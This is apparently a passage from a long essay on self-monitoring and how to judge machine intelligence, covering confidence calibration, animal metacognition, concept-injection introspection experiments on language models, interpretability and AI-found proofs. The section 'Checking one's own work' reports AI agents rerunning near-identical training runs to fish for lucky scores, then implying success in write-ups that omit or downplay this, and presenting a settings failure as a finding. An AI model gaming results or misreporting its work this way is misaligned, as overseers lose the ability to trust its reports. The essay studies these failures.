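The meta level can steer the student's work without a third level to check it, so the scheme avoids the endless regress that worried Ryle.

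### How good is a confidence judgement?

Psychologists often measure monitoring by asking people how confident they are in each answer. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the rate of being right, so that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. It is sensitive if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose three people answer the same ten questions and each gets seven right:

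| | Confidence in the seven right answers | Confidence in the three wrong answers | Average confidence | Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 70% for all | 70% for all | 70% | 50% |
| Dan | 99% for all | 90% for all | 96.3% | 100% |
| Eve | 100% for five, 40% for two | 40% for all | 70% | 86% |

The last column compares each right answer with each wrong one, which makes 7 × 3 = 21 pairs, and counts a tie as half. Cara is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity. Dan is sensitive but poorly calibrated, since his confidence separates his right answers from his wrong ones but is far too high. Eve is calibrated, because she got all five of her 100% answers and two of her five 40% answers right, and she is also fairly sensitive.

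Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and asking an expert instead loses 0.2. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − 4(1 − *p*) points on average, which is better than asking when *p* is above 0.76. Cara therefore asks every time and scores −2. Dan answers everything and scores 7 − 12 = −5. Eve answers five questions, asks about the other five, and scores 5 − 1 = 4.

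All three know the same amount, and their scores differ only because of how well they judge what they know. People use the same kind of judgement to decide when to stop working, check a result or try another method.

Dan's problem is easy to fix. If somebody told him to treat any confidence below 95% as a warning, he would ask three times and score 7 − 0.6 = 6.4. No such threshold would help Cara, because she reports the same confidence for every answer.

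However, sensitivity doesn't show that a person is looking inward. Eve may just have noticed that some questions were about obscure subjects, which anyone could see. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that confidence can track accuracy even if it rests only on evidence about the question.

### Letting a monkey decline

Animals can't state their confidence as a percentage, but they can decline a test. In *Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember* (2001), Robert Hampton showed monkeys a picture and then made them wait. On most trials, a monkey could then choose between a memory test and a small, certain reward. If it took the test, it got a better reward for picking the original picture out of four and nothing for picking wrongly. On the remaining trials, it had to take the test.

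The monkeys did better on tests they chose than on tests they had to take, which suggests that they declined when their memory was poor. They had to choose before the four pictures appeared, so they could not have been reacting to the sight of a difficult test. When Hampton occasionally left out the first picture, so there was nothing to remember, the monkeys declined much more often.

Sceptics such as the philosopher Peter Carruthers replied that such results don't require an animal to think about its own mind. A weak memory might make a monkey less inclined to take the test, much as weak hunger makes it less inclined to eat. Singh and colleagues observe that researchers needed recordings from animals' brains as well as behaviour to make progress on this question. Hampton's experiment is good evidence that the state of a monkey's memory guides its choices, but much weaker evidence that the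 monkey thinks about its memory.

### Does intelligence require self-monitoring?

A laptop measures the temperature of its own processor and slows down when it gets too hot. It tracks one of its own states and uses the result to guide what it does, but nobody would call it intelligent for that. Even tracking the quality of its own judgements wouldn't make a system intelligent, since a simple spam filter does this when it passes doubtful messages to a person. So self-monitoring isn't sufficient for intelligence.

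It is harder to say whether intelligence requires self-monitoring. Ryle's mountaineer adjusts to every foothold without stopping to reflect, and an expert typist doesn't think about her fingers, but both may still be monitoring what they do. In 2010 the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump had skilled typists use a program that secretly corrected some of their mistakes on the screen and inserted mistakes they had not made. The typists tended to take the credit for the corrected words and the blame for the inserted errors. Yet they slowed down after their own mistakes and not after the inserted ones. Some process was tracking what their fingers had done, even though their reports matched the screen.

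A better reason to doubt that self-monitoring is necessary for intelligence is that only a system that can be wrong benefits from it. A chess player who always saw the best move at once would gain nothing from checking it, and she would be no less intelligent for that. All the animals, people and machines we know make mistakes and have limited time, so in practice self-monitoring makes them much more capable, but its usefulness doesn't make it part of what intelligence is.

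All of this is compatible with the input-output view, because declining, asking and checking are behaviours. The lookup machine could print "I'm not sure, dear" in the same conversations where Aunt Bertha would have been unsure, matching her calibration and her sensitivity. Anyone who requires self-monitoring as a further condition for intelligence must therefore mean a process that produces such replies by tracking the system's own state, and evidence for that is harder to get.

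### True reports that models learned from text

Early research on self-monitoring in language models measured confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models answer questions and then estimate the probability that their answers were right. The larger models were fairly well calibrated when the questions came in a suitable format. The team also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of question, but were less well calibrated there. The models are now obsolete, but the study showed that a network trained on text can produce useful estimates of which questions it can answer correctly.

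Such estimates may come from knowledge about which questions are hard, not from access to the model's own states. A model could learn from its training text that few people can name the mayor of a small village, and lower its confidence on similar questions. Its low confidence would be accurate, but another model could have given the same estimate after reading the question.

The same problem affects what models say about how they work. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the usual design for language models. It may say this only because its developers trained it to, without inspecting its own structure. Learned descriptions can also be false. Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when researchers asked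 how it had done so, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

People do this too. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose from four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair on the far right, but said they had chosen it for its quality.

One way to separate self-access from learned knowledge is to test whether an outsider could do as well. Singh and colleagues applied this test to an earlier experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model read short descriptions of good and bad actions. The experimenters sorted the descriptions into two groups according to the model's internal activity, showed the model some examples from each group and asked it to sort new ones. It did much better than chance, so it seemed able to read its own activity.

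But the groups also differed in meaning, so the model could have sorted the descriptions by their content. When Singh and colleagues defined the groups by an arbitrary pattern in the activity, unrelated to right and wrong, the model did little better than it would have by always naming the larger group.

Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in an experiment on conflicting information. A model that has learned that the capital of France is Paris might be given a text claiming it is Rome. Experimenters measured how strongly the model's activity encoded each answer, and prompted the model to predict the result as one of three levels. Singh's team trained a simple probe that received only the names "France" and "Rome". For Gemma-3-27B, this probe predicted the strength of the learned answer correctly 57% of the time, compared with 48% for the model itself.

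Other researchers have used better controls. Singh and colleagues describe work by Felix Binder and colleagues (2024), who found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a different model with the same information. In 2025 Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights, such as how much the price of a flat matters compared with its size. The models then reported their weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have learned them from text, so this is good evidence of some self-knowledge. It doesn't show that a model monitors itself as it chooses, because training may have stored the knowledge along with the preference.

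### Planting a thought

Another method is to change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes too. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in the study mentioned above on introspection, or reporting on one's own internal states, which first appeared in 2025. Lindsey recorded a model's activity when it was about to talk about a word such as "bread", then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern for that word. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its mind, added the pattern to its activity in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

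A trial counted as a success only if the model first said that it noticed an injected thought and then named the right concept. If it had named the concept first, it could have worked out what had happened by reading its own answer.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, gave a correct report in about 20% of trials with an injection when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. At these rates, in 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, the model would correctly report 20 injections and report nothing in the other 180 trials, 80 of which also had an injection. A report would therefore be good evidence of an injection, but the lack of one would be very weak evidence that there was none. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

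In one of the failures, after an injection of "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected pattern had affected what the model wrote, but not its report of whether it detected an injection.

Lindsey also tested some less interesting explanations. The injected patterns might have made the model say yes to everything, but they did not increase its yes answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. They might also have made the model more likely to mention the word, and claiming to detect a thought gave it a way to do so. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept it chose if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

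In another experiment, Lindsey put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's previous answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Normally the model said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before that answer, it said it had meant to write the word. The model seems to have compared the word with its own earlier activity, unlike the typists, who judged their words by what was on the screen. This is closer to useful self-monitoring than the first experiment, because nobody had told the model to look for an injected thought.

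### Detecting a thought or detecting that something is odd

Researchers repeated the experiment on open models, whose activity anyone can record and change. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could detect concepts that the experimenters had injected, even though they stopped injecting before it answered. Stopping first matters because an injection that continues during the answer can directly change the model's words.

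Smaller models did worse under stricter controls. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) measured how much an injection raised the probability of answering yes, both to the question about injected thoughts and to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In small models, a general shift towards yes explained the whole effect. Opus 4.1 passed Lindsey's version of this test, so the finding doesn't refute the original result, but it shows that a yes is weak evidence of introspection without the control.

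Others question whether models know what they have detected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored separately whether Qwen and Llama models claimed to detect a thought and whether they named the right one. They concluded that the models notice an anomaly but can't identify the concept. Lindsey's results partly support this. When Lindsey injected random patterns at a much greater strength, Opus 4.1 reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it named followed no clear pattern. But Opus 4.1's 20% success rate counts only trials in which it named the right concept, so Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion may not apply to it.

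Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish an injected thought from other anomalies. They added a condition in which they left the model's internal activity alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. When the only options were an injected thought or nothing unusual, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. The mistake is understandable, because the prompt had put the model in an unusual state and neither option described it. In a fairer test, the researchers added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama then performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing unusual had happened.

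So these two models' reports seem to reflect a general sense that something is unusual. This doesn't show that Claude would fail in the same way. Singh's team did not have access to Claude Opus 4.1, and in another of Lindsey's experiments that model could copy out a sentence correctly while also naming the thought that was injected as it read the sentence.

Singh and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it involves what they call second-order computation, in which one internal state represents something about another. They imagine a rule that prints a warning whenever a model's total activity exceeds a threshold. The rule could detect injections reliably, and its reports would depend on the model's internal state, but it would not represent that state as a thought. Lindsey includes a similar requirement in his definition of introspection and accepts that the experiments do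 not demonstrate it directly.

To find out, researchers have to trace how a network produces its reports. Singh and colleagues cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Macar and colleagues, as a first step. The requirement is reasonable for the claim that a model inspects its own thoughts, but it is too strict for self-monitoring in general, because even a crude warning signal can prompt a system to stop and check.

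None of this research is about conscious experience, and Lindsey explicitly sets that question aside. Logan and Crump's study of typists shows that monitoring can guide a person's actions without reaching their conscious judgement. Conversely, a baby may feel pain without assessing its own performance. In Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 sometimes described what an injected thought felt like. The experiments can confirm that it detected something and named the right concept, but not that it felt anything, and Lindsey warns that the model may invent such descriptions.

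### Checking one's own work

Long projects test self-monitoring more naturally, because an agent that overlooks an early mistake may build on it for hours. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, asked two agents to invent a method for training language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

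Both models implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded. They had repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances of a lucky score. If a method leaves the true score at 60 and chance moves each result with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will average about 61.5, which looks like an improvement. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out.

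The written reasoning of both models shows they recognised that the repeated runs would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the monitoring worked, at least at that moment, but it didn't control what the models did or reported. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Whatever the cause, a person had to check all the results, so the models' self-monitoring saved no work.

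A second Epoch project found a clearer failure of monitoring. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A researcher who asked why so many answers were missing would probably have checked the settings first.

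Newer models still fall short on this kind of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Models may miss faults in their own work partly because they are biased in its favour. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could worsen it.

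A model might favour its own work because it recognises it or, more simply, because it judges the work by the same standard it used to produce it. In the earlier Epoch project, Claude Fable 5.1 saw many examples of the organisation's style and still produced a cluttered chart. If it did so because its standard for a good chart is to include as much as possible, it will also give the chart a high mark. Asking it to check again won't help, because it will apply the same standard.

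That would also help explain why the agents in TasteVal recovered from many of their early mistakes. They got a score after every experiment, so they could find out that an idea had failed even when they judged it to be good.

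## How should machine intelligence be judged if behaviour is not enough?

A machine that overestimates its own performance needs to be judged by others against a clear standard. One possible standard is successful behaviour on tasks too varied for memorised answers to help. A stricter one also requires evidence that internal functions such as planning produce that behaviour. A third requires the machine to work the way people do.

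### When a table beats an equation

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of measured distances. EQUATION calculates *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance.

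Two scientists could agree on all this and still disagree about which program understands falling better. One thinks understanding consists at least partly in performance, and chooses LOOK-UP. The other thinks performance is only evidence of understanding, and chooses EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time. Huili Chen and colleagues call these views ability-based and model-based accounts of understanding.

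EQUATION can still rank above LOOK-UP on an ability-based account if the test includes new cases. If the table has entries only for whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres. But examiners have to decide which new cases matter, and EQUATION would do badly on a test with feathers because it ignores air resistance. Huili Chen and colleagues ask whether examiners who make such choices already rely on an idea of what a good internal model would capture. If so, the two accounts may be closer in practice than they look.

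Their procedure for settling a claim about a machine's understanding has five steps:

1. Name the system, for example a trained network alone or the same network with a search engine.
2. Name what it is supposed to understand.
3. Say what would count as understanding, including any requirement about the system's history or experience.
4. Check that the evidence fits that account, and narrow the claim if it goes further than the evidence.
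5. Give a verdict.

GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on an American bar exam, for instance. Examiners accept a good score from a law student partly because students who do well can usually handle cases they haven't seen. That may not be true of a language model, so the fourth step might narrow the claim from "it understands the law" to "it can answer bar exam questions".

### How much does a failure prove?

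*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two common strategies for arguing that language models have no mental states. The first, the robustness strategy, starts from fragile behaviour. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect that the student memorised the answers. Similarly, a model with a general ability should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough, so a failure at one of them should make us less confident that the model has the ability.

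Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning but think people apply it too quickly, because a failure can have other causes. Language models used to miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry". They receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make predictable mistakes, and nobody concludes from these that they can't reason. For example, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's.

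It is also unclear how new a test question has to be. Changing the names in a familiar story probably does not rule out memorising, but requiring complete novelty would be unfair, because people also do better on familiar kinds of problem.

A single mistake is weak evidence that a system lacks the ability being tested. The evidence is strong when performance collapses after small changes, as the taxi network's did after occasional detours, but even that doesn't show that the system has no mental states at all.

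### Does the training explain the behaviour away?

The second argument, the etiological strategy, starts from how the behaviour came about. In one version, a model's training already explains what it writes, so we have no reason to add beliefs or reasoning to the explanation. Vannacci made this kind of argument in a reply in *Nature*.

Grzankowski and colleagues answer that explaining a model's behaviour by its training rules out mental states only if the two explanations compete and the training explanation is better. Often they don't compete. A model that learns to continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is practising logic as well as predicting text, and it might get good at prediction by learning to reason. Moreover, the training explanation fits anything a model writes, so we can't use it to predict what the model will get right. The hypothesis that a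 model can work out what other people believe predicts that it should also cope with new stories about people who are mistaken.

The argument is much stronger against reports of feelings. Human writing is full of descriptions of pain and joy, and a model trained on it would produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything.

In another version, a model's training is the wrong kind of history for having mental states. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots", argued that the text these models produce has no communicative intent behind it, since the models were never trained by sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a network might learn to represent people's intentions from text, or from later training that rewards answers people like. The critic would have to show both that this hasn't happened and that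 understanding requires the missing history.

Their own view is that we may ascribe beliefs, desires and knowledge to language models if we understand these in an undemanding way, for example as internal states that carry information and have the usual effects on behaviour. They are much more cautious about consciousness. This is reasonable, but the conclusion depends largely on the choice of definition, since someone who thinks belief requires more can accept every fact about the models and still reject it.

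### What new proofs rule out

Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, observes that people who deny that AI can think usually expect it to fail when it has to extend a line of reasoning to a new case. That expectation can be tested, and it has now faced severe tests in mathematics.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, many of them solutions to long-open problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely an efficient program can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. The proof checker Lean certified it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found that it used a completely new construction, which she called "alien craziness". A day after the release, humans understood hardly any of the 372 proofs.

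Nobody had written this proof before, so the system can't have looked it up. It can't have tried every possible proof either. An alphabet of 100 symbols gives 10²⁰⁰ strings of just 100 characters, and these proofs are far longer. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge obtained with Anthropic's models in November, runs to 17.4 million lines. Any system that finds such proofs must have a very effective way of narrowing the search.

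The results also count against the idea that models repeat whatever most experts have written. Aaronson calls one of the October proofs, about quantum computing, the opposite of what most researchers expected. Another result is about multiplying two *n* × *n* grids of numbers, where the number of steps needed grows roughly as *n* to some fixed power. Colleagues often told Aaronson with extreme confidence that this power was 2, according to *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), but OpenAI proved that it is 9/4.

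Several explanations of how the systems work remain possible. They might combine known techniques in new ways, explore many lines of argument guided by learned judgement, as MuZero explores moves, or do something closer to human insight. An earlier AI result, a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős, used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Human mathematicians also sometimes make discoveries by combining distant ideas, so a critic can't dismiss a proof just because it draws on known ideas.

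The proofs don't affect Block's argument. His imaginary table contains a sensible reply to everything, so it would include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. He and the behaviourists can agree that OpenAI's system is not such a table and still disagree about whether the table would be intelligent.

Proving a conjecture also differs from most work, because a conjecture has an exact statement and a program can check the answer. Moshkovitz complained that the Unique Games paper was too badly written for anyone to read without AI help. But when she asked OpenAI's Astra what one part of the construction achieved, it pieced together an answer from claims throughout the paper. Proving a theorem, writing the proof up clearly and answering questions about it are different abilities, and evidence for one is only indirect evidence for the others.

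In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about sceptics who say they will reconsider once AI achieves a particular thing, then pick something harder when it does. The complaint is fair against anyone who doubted AI because of what it could not do. It is less fair against those who, like Block, always cared about the process, though they should say in advance what evidence about the process would change their minds.

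### What would evidence from inside look like?

Beckmann and Queloz set several conditions for treating a pattern of activity as a representation of something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern should respond to the bridge in many forms, and its strongest responses should be only to the bridge. It should also help cause the network's behaviour in a way that explains why the network succeeds at tasks involving the bridge.

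Evidence about a machine's internal workings is not enough without evidence about its behaviour. As Huili Chen and colleagues point out, we would hesitate to say that somebody understood the law of gravitation if they kept misapplying it, even if a scan showed that their brain encoded the law.

The main practical difficulty is that researchers can see only part of what a large network does. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, spent years trying to understand them fully. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this has proven difficult and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

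Readings of a model's internals can also be wrong. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. The earlier version averaged measurements from many positions in a text, and some were noisy enough to corrupt the average. The new version mostly ignores those measurements and filters out spurious words. Its readings were more reliable on the researchers' tests, but any such filter could also remove a strange but correct reading.

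Positive findings about a network's internal workings deserve more weight than negative ones. If changing a network's stored plan changes its route as predicted, the network uses the plan, but researchers who find no plan may have looked in the wrong place. Judging a network this way also requires access to its internal activity, which companies rarely give outsiders for their best models.

Still, behaviour may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so an observer can learn less from its text about how it got the answer.

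### Scoring a machine for its likeness to people

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, apply the third standard to Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its makers proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind. Da Pelo and colleagues object that this proposal commits an "ascription fallacy" by explaining a machine's output with the theory that explains the same output in people. They distinguish functional models, which reproduce what people do, from structural models, which also reproduce how people do it, and treat the difference as a matter of degree.

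To measure it, they list what psychologists think people need for the two-step task, in which a first choice usually but not always leads to a particular screen. They then check whether Centaur has each item:

| Requirement | Weight | Centaur's score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts stored values after each reward | 1/3 | 0 | Its connections stay fixed during the task |
| Combines the chance of reaching each screen with that screen's value | 1/3 | 0 | Its design has no explicit step for this |
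| Keeps information until the outcome | 1/6 | 1 | Its input includes the whole session |
| Can hold only a few items in memory | 1/6 | 0 | It can consult everything in its input |

Centaur's structural score is therefore 1/6, or 0.17. It scores 0.96 for matching human performance and 0.37 for generality, because it can't see, feel or move. With half the weight on structure and a quarter on each of the other two, its overall score is 0.42.

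The first two zeros are open to question. A network with fixed connections can learn from rewards through its activity, as the bandit networks did. The Sokoban network planned without a built-in planning step, so the lack of one in Centaur's design doesn't show that training produced nothing equivalent. Probes and interventions could test whether it did. If both zeros became ones, the overall score would rise to about 0.75, whereas it stayed between 0.32 and 0.51 when Da Pelo and colleagues changed the weights by 30% to check their result.

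They also tried to show that human-like choices don't require Centaur's special training. They gave five general language models information about the task and measured how well each predicted people's choices, with lower scores being better and guessing scoring 0.69. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, compared with 0.51 for Centaur and 0.61 for a standard psychological model. But when the researchers removed information about the current round's reward, which people don't have when they choose, two of the models' scores rose to 0.67 and 0.69, hardly better than guessing. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the models could match Centaur without that information. The general point doesn't depend on this comparison, since a list of four rules can produce the same pattern of choices as planning.

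The scheme has a more basic problem as a measure of intelligence, because it penalises machines for outperforming people. In the last row of the table, Centaur loses marks because it remembers more than a person can. The scheme treats accuracy in the same way. If people get 70% of answers right, a machine that gets 100% differs from them by 0.3, so its accuracy score is 1/(1 + 0.3), or 0.77. A machine that gets 40% has the same score. This makes sense for Da Pelo and colleagues, who want to know whether a model can help to explain human thought. But a standard that penalised Block's Martians for their perfect memories would be measuring their similarity to people rather than their intelligence.

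The second standard can go wrong in the same way if its list of functions merely describes humans. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. People usually feel uncomfortable when they see evidence against their beliefs, and some theories treat this discomfort as part of what a belief is. On those theories, a machine without it would have no beliefs, however well it used its information. By contrast, under a very loose definition, even a simple chess computer would have beliefs.

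One way to test whether a function matters to intelligence is to ask what a system would lose without it. An agent that can't hold a goal or predict the results of its actions will fail at many things, unless some other process does the same job. Removing a human memory limit, by contrast, has no obvious disadvantage. Masley makes a similar point about the word "lift", which people once used only for humans and animals but now apply to forklifts without objection.

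### A chess table and a chess program

Two chess machines make a simple example because we know exactly how both work. Suppose one has a table of the best move in every ending with a king and rook against a lone king. There are at most 64 × 63 × 62 ways to place the three pieces, and either side may be about to move, so the table needs fewer than 500,000 entries. The other machine works without a table, using the rules of chess to find the positions that could arise over the next few moves. It gives each position a rough score and chooses the move that leads to the best position it can force.

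In these endings, the table always wins in the fewest possible moves, while the searching program sometimes takes longer. Like LOOK-UP, the table scores higher on the cases it was built for.

The program does better than the table on a broader test. If we add a pawn, the table has no entry for the position, but the program searches as before. Somebody could extend the table, but each extra piece multiplies the number of arrangements by about 60, and a game of chess starts with 32 pieces. If we change the rules so that a rook can move at most three squares, many of the table's entries become wrong, while the program needs only one new rule. However, a person has to update either machine, because neither would detect that the rules were different.

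The internal workings of the program and the table explain the results. The program has a world model, since its rules predict the position after each move, and it plans by comparing the consequences of different moves. Changing its rule for the rook changes its choices wherever that rule matters, while the table has no such rule to change. But the program doesn't learn new games or judge how reliable its own choices are, so it meets only part of the second standard, and only for chess.

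Likeness to people is a much less helpful basis for comparing the two machines. Strong human players consider relatively few moves and rely heavily on patterns they recognise, whereas a program may examine millions of positions. Both machines would score badly on likeness, and their scores would do little to explain why only one of them can cope with an extra pawn.

Many real chess programs use both methods. They search through possible moves during most of the game and consult a table once only a few pieces remain. To tell whether such a program planned a particular winning move, a judge has to know which method produced it.
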